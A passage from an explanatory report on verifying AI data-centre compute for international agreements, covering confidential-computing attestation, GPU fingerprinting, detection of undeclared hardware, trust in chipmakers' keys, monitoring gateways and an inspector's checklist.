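| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Processors in its registry | Registering each machine is costly, and may require witnesses on site |
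| Proof of Cloud | The provider that certifies the server's TPM | Intel TDX in the prototype | The provider may lie |

None of these endorsements names the GPUs, so a manifest must still link the GPUs to each server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Microsoft's Azure gave confidential VMs a provider-signed statement, but Google Cloud did not give one to its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Because Google publishes its firmware, someone could run it on a private server and get a quote that appears to come from Google. According to the post, Google was working on a way to bind these machines to its cloud.

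### Proof of Cloud, step by step

*Proof of Cloud* is the most complete of these designs. It links a confidential VM to a TPM whose certificate comes from the data centre's operator. In the stronger of its two versions, the tenant rents a whole physical server, and the design assumes all host software may be hostile.

1. *The provider certifies the physical TPM.* The certificate identifies one chassis and states that it is in the provider's data centre.

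2. *The processor measures the host's software.* An Intel feature called TXT records the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program in two of the physical TPM's registers, numbers 17 and 18.

3. *The virtual TPM creates a signing key.* The key works only while registers 17 and 18 contain the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half, which connects the key to the certified chassis.

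4. *The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its quote.* Intel's signature now covers the link to the TPM.

5. *The verifier compares the evidence.* It checks the nonce, both certificate chains and the hash of the key. It also checks that the TPM's record of the VM's start-up agrees with the measurements in the quote.

The TPM's certificate identifies the machine, and the matching measurements in the last comparison connect the VM to it. The measurements alone cannot identify the machine, because two servers with identical software have identical measurements. If a host runs the VM on one server and forwards the TPM requests to another, the second server's key should work only under approved host software, so altered software cannot use it.

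The other version is for ordinary cloud VMs, where the provider runs the virtual TPM. The tenant must then trust the provider to connect the two honestly. AMD's processors cannot yet use the design because they lack runtime registers. Reading a TPM is also slow by the standards of these checks, though the delay would hardly matter for an hourly check. Sakurai cites figures of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one.

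*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that accepted evidence comes from one physical platform. The proof assumes an attacker who controls software but cannot touch the hardware. It also assumes that the provider issues certificates honestly and does not tamper with its own servers, and that nobody compromised a server before it arrived.

It also assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, an assumption that key theft breaks. Someone with a stolen PCK might rent a server in the approved data centre and put that server's TPM key into a forged quote, while the real work ran elsewhere. The verifier can detect this with a provider-signed list that pairs each TPM with its processor's identity, because the stolen key would belong to a different processor. A key stolen from a processor inside the data centre could still pass this check.

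The design gives a cloud customer a signed statement about a particular chassis in place of vague trust in the provider. The data centre's owner signs that statement, so a customer who suspects the owner still has to rely on the owner's word.

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

A GPU contains dozens or hundreds of small processors, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each region of memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses these delays as a fingerprint. Its program measures the delay from every small processor to a set of memory locations and stores a summary with hashes of the code and settings. The program needs no administrator rights and no key from NVIDIA.

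The fingerprint stayed very stable while an RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours. Across the 358 snapshots the program took, the typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average delay.

The pattern also reveals the type of chip, so it could expose an operator who bills for a B200 but supplies an older chip. A V100 showed one uniform memory system. An H200 split into two groups of 66 processors, and reaching the other group's memory took 31 extra cycles. A B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, split into two groups of 74, with a penalty of 30 cycles.

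A cluster needs a method that can tell individual chips apart, and the evidence for this is weaker. Alpay and Alpay report 100 per cent accuracy, but they compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, with 170 and 188 processors respectively, so the test does not show that the method can distinguish 1,152 H100s from one another. The paper acknowledges this and relies on earlier research for chips of the same model.

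Alpay and Alpay add a location test based on the speed of signals in optical fibre. If a message takes time t to reach the server and return, the server cannot be farther away than

distance = ½ × t × ⅔ × the speed of light.

A reply in 0.79 milliseconds puts the server within 79 km of the measuring point. A host can delay its replies but cannot make them arrive faster than the signal travels, so a quick reply is good evidence that the server is near, but a slow one does not show where it is. Measurements from 168 points around the world placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The V100, which had fewer measuring points nearby, was placed within 270 km. An accuracy of 44 km is still too coarse to distinguish between two buildings in the same city.

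Alpay and Alpay argue that the two tests support each other, because a machine that relays the network messages would not have the right GPU's fingerprint. This holds as long as the measuring program reports what it actually measures. But the GPU does not sign the timings, so an owner with a stolen CPU key could run a fake VM that returns a recorded fingerprint with a little noise added. The hashes would only show that nobody changed the summary afterwards, so they would not reveal that no GPU had produced it.

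## What an outside inspector can conclude from the claim

Suppose a treaty body wants a reliable record of which workloads ran on the example cluster during its 90-day job. Its inspector wants accurate information from the cluster's owner, who wants to keep its models and data secret from the inspector. Confidential VMs keep a cloud customer's data secret from the host, but in an inspection their encryption also prevents the inspector from seeing what is inside them.

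### From a cluster claim to a record of workloads

A hash of the training program doesn't show what data the program processed or what model it produced, so the approved software has to record both. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in 2023. As Ansari summarises it, firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and log its hash. Inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that matched the logs. A neutral cluster that both sides trusted would check the history. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, too inefficient at that scale.

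Baker and colleagues describe a similar record, in which the chips sign certificates stating that particular code and data produced a particular model. In the example job, the attested VMs could sign a hash of the weights at every checkpoint, along with hashes of the training data used since the last one. The inspector could then choose two checkpoints and have trusted machines repeat the training between them. An approximate match would support the record for that stretch, but Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might design data to make a false history look reproducible.

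Even a perfect certificate covers only work that the owner's software recorded.

### Undeclared hardware

Evidence of undeclared hardware has to come from sources other than attestation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a facility can be before current methods miss it. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
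|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | Very low |

A secret copy of the example cluster would draw about 1.2 MW, which is below the 10 MW limit for satellite detection, so satellites would probably miss it. That limit comes from a single image classifier, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them.

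Sales records help more with counting chips than with finding them. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 800 clusters of 1,152 chips each.

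New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement began. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips until they are destroyed.

The cluster claim can contribute to this count. If a registry shows that the owner bought 5,000 GPUs and the claim accounts for 1,152, the inspector knows to ask about the other 3,848. This comparison works even if the owner has stolen a CPU key.

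### Declared GPUs outside confidential mode

Between checks, an owner could reset the GPUs out of confidential mode and run other work on them from the host. If the owner turns the mode back on before the next check, the new evidence will look the same as before.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out a related gap: evidence about one confidential VM says nothing about a second VM on the same machine. Protected PCIe narrows this gap by giving all eight GPUs to one VM, but only while that VM is running. Gloria Z also shows how little hidden use might matter in a large data centre:

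10,000 GPUs × 1% × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁷ seconds = 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 116 days of hidden work, and it reaches the strict limit on training in one proposed treaty. At the same rate, the example cluster would need all its GPUs for about ten days. The rate is close to an H100's peak, so real training would probably take two or three times as long.

If the owner overstates the slowdown from confidential mode, the inspector could find it hard to notice the spare days this creates. For 144 B200 servers, the earlier estimate of the slowdown was 24 to 38 per cent. If the true figure was 24 per cent and the owner reported 38, the owner would gain about nine spare days in a 90-day job. The inspector should therefore measure the job's normal speed on a few supervised servers before the job starts.

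The inspector can compare the approved software's log of GPU sessions with readings from power meters that the owner does not control. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, or for chips that use more power than the work requires. These checks are imprecise, so they are better at exposing days of hidden work than hidden work that constantly uses 1 per cent of computing capacity. Gloria Z proposes another test, in which the GPU must quickly calculate something from weights that are supposed to be in its memory. If the owner has replaced those weights with another model, the answer should arrive too late.

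A stricter approach would make the monitored mode permanent. If the monitoring depended on secure boot, Baker and colleagues would treat switching it off as tampering. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a GPU falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. An inspector could withhold renewal until it had checked the GPU's records, but this would also give the inspector the power to shut down the cluster. Many states would probably refuse this. Ansari also rates the hardware as still needing research.

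### Manufacturers' keys and verifiers

All the evidence in the example job depends on root keys that Intel and NVIDIA hold. Even the local verifier that Intel allows needs data from NVIDIA.

Whoever controls a chipmaker's certifying key could produce valid evidence for a chip that doesn't exist, without stealing anything from a server. How much this matters depends on who is inspecting whom. An American inspector might accept NVIDIA's signatures from a cluster in China, but a Chinese inspector visiting an American cluster would have to consider that the US government could compel NVIDIA or Intel to sign something false.

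A rival could reduce its dependence on the makers by running its own verifier and keeping its own copies of the reference values and revocation lists. NVIDIA could then no longer secretly change a verification result, but it could still certify a fake chip. Requiring signatures from two makers would help only if they answered to different governments, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

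Baker and colleagues think it may also be feasible to revoke the maker's key for approving firmware and give the inspector this authority. The two sides could then examine a firmware version together, and the maker could not replace it with one that falsified the logs. This would not reveal a backdoor in the chip itself.

Checking the chip itself is much harder. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) cites a hidden flaw that researchers created by changing only the chemical impurities in a chip, which was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A rival state should therefore treat the makers' signatures as one source of evidence among several.

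### What the evidence reveals

The owner has reasons to withhold the evidence even if the cluster complies. Intel's sample token lists the exact driver and VBIOS versions, and a hostile inspector could look up the known flaws in each. Sun and colleagues warn that permanent identifiers let a recipient link separate attestations to the same machine. They also say the nonce must not contain information about a user or workload.

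One solution is to run the cluster verifier in a facility that the inspector and the cluster's owner both secure. The inspector protects the machines from tampering, and the owner controls what information leaves. The verifier reads all the evidence but releases only the results both sides have agreed to share.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What the verifier could release |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifiers | Which chips the owner has, and when they move | The number of different chips, and how many are missing from the registry |
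| Labels and connections | How the owner builds its clusters | Whether the connections match the manifest |
| Firmware and driver versions | Which known flaws remain open | Whether every version meets the agreed minimum |
| Software measurements | Which known programs the owner uses | Whether every program is on the approved list |
| Times of restarts and failures | How reliable the cluster is | Whether any unexplained gap exceeds the agreed limit |

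The registry comparison has to happen inside the facility, because an inspector who receives only a pass cannot check whether the same GPU appeared in another cluster's claim. The facility could keep keyed hashes of the identifiers for the comparison. Nobody can compute these hashes without a secret key, so the inspector could not test them against a list of known chips.

Even a pass-or-fail result reveals some information. Hourly results for each of 144 servers give 3,456 yes-or-no answers a day, while an hourly result for the whole cluster gives only 24. Cankaya notes that a malicious device could also send information by failing on purpose, and recommends agreeing on how many failures to allow before investigating.

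Confidential checks on AI have been tried at least once. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Baker and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot for confidential safety evaluations. It did not test whether an owner had declared all its computing.

### Existing chips or separate devices

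Gloria Z argues for using existing confidential computing. Companies already sell AI services on it because customers want privacy, so a treaty body could add its own checks to systems that businesses have reason to maintain. Baker and colleagues add that security features inside a chip give a more direct view of its work than outside sensors do.

But Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips would stay secure against a determined owner. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. If a flaw in the silicon affected 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that current AI chips have had too little real-world testing to justify confidence in their security.

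Ansari argues that a state could not economically open and probe thousands of chips one by one. This argument is reasonable for attacks that need a specialised laboratory, but it does not cover cheap attacks on the memory connection. At 15 minutes per server, one technician could use the TEE.fail attack on all 144 servers in 36 hours.

With separate devices, an inspector does not have to rely on the AI chips to report on themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world.

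1. The gateway rewrites unused parts of each packet's header and changes its timing, so that the owner cannot hide messages there.

2. It hashes the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. A passive optical splitter copies this signal to the owner, who can confirm that nothing else is leaving.

3. The owner stores the original data.

4. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would produce it.

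If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 0.1 per cent of records false, 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of detection, however much data the cluster sends.

The gateway catches the results of undeclared work as they leave the cluster, but it does not detect the work itself. Preventing someone from carrying a finished model out on a disk would require guards or cameras. The gateway also does not cover undeclared sites.

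Confidential VMs encrypt their traffic before it reaches the gateway, so the owner would have to store the session keys for the facility to decrypt the traffic later. An owner who could choose those keys freely might hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both sides generate the keys together.

Cankaya's broader design assumes that rival states will never fully trust the same complex chip. Each side would repeat the sampled work on its own computers, and neither would accept a result until the two agreed. As evidence, Cankaya cites nuclear arms control, where three decades of research produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. The design goals, which are not measured results, are to add the equipment within weeks or months and for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent.

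Another option is to put a monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how several states could trust such devices, including through a standard design. Ansari reports that its designers are confident some version is feasible but think strong physical security could take several years. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab planned to release its first governance design profile in late 2026.

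The estimates of readiness vary with the task.

| Source | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari | On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Ansari | Remote attestation on commercial hardware | Near-term, with engineering but no basic research |
| Ansari | Attestation that resists a state | Needs research and development |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable with relatively little preparation |
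| Baker and colleagues | Security features in chips, network taps and outside sensors | Likely open to evasion until research makes substantial progress |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A demonstration gateway | A small engineering team for a few months |

Ansari's rating for attestation rests partly on the lack of support for multiple GPUs. NVIDIA has since added that support within eight-GPU servers, but the concerns about physical attacks and trust in the makers remain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic overall and expects that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre.

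A domestic regulator could reasonably start with existing confidential computing and site inspections, since it can demand records and usually has no reason to suspect the chipmaker. Rival states have a stronger case for separate devices. But researchers have spent years attacking confidential computing and have not had a finished gateway to attack, so the gateway's shorter list of known flaws is not evidence that it is safer. If a cluster already runs in confidential mode, inspectors can check the gateway's records against the cluster's attestation evidence with little extra work.

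### A checklist for the inspector

The inspector and owner should agree on this list, and on the steps that follow a failed check, before the job starts. Cankaya recommends testing the system first to learn which false alarms are common. Otherwise, the owner could dismiss real violations as faults, or the inspector could treat every fault as a violation.

| Part of the claim | What to check | What remains uncertain if the check fails |
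|---|---|---|
| 1. Genuine components | Has the inspector's own verifier checked every signature, using independently obtained certificates and revocation lists? | Whether all the components exist |
| 1. Genuine components | Do the GPU identifiers match the chip registry, and has the inspector accounted for the owner's other chips? | How much hardware the owner has left out |
| 2. Right mode and firmware | Did the inspector set the minimum versions, and has somebody outside the owner's control examined the firmware? | Whether the firmware reports honestly |
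| 2. Right mode and firmware | Do the session log, power readings and measured job speed agree? | Whether the GPUs did other work between checks |
| 3. Components belong together | Does the claim name its binding method, and has the inspector opened a random sample of servers to look for interposers and swapped GPUs? | Whether the VMs used the GPUs listed |
| 4. No other access to the data | Has the inspector traced every cable that leaves the cluster, and does an independent device record the traffic? | Whether data or finished models left unrecorded |
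| 5. Declared software and job | Can the inspector rebuild the approved software from source and get the same measurements? | What the measured program does |
| 5. Declared software and job | Did randomly chosen parts of the training record give the same results when trusted machines repeated them? | Which data and models the job used |
| 6. All of it holds now | Did the inspector choose the challenge times at random, and has the owner explained every gap? | What happened between challenges |
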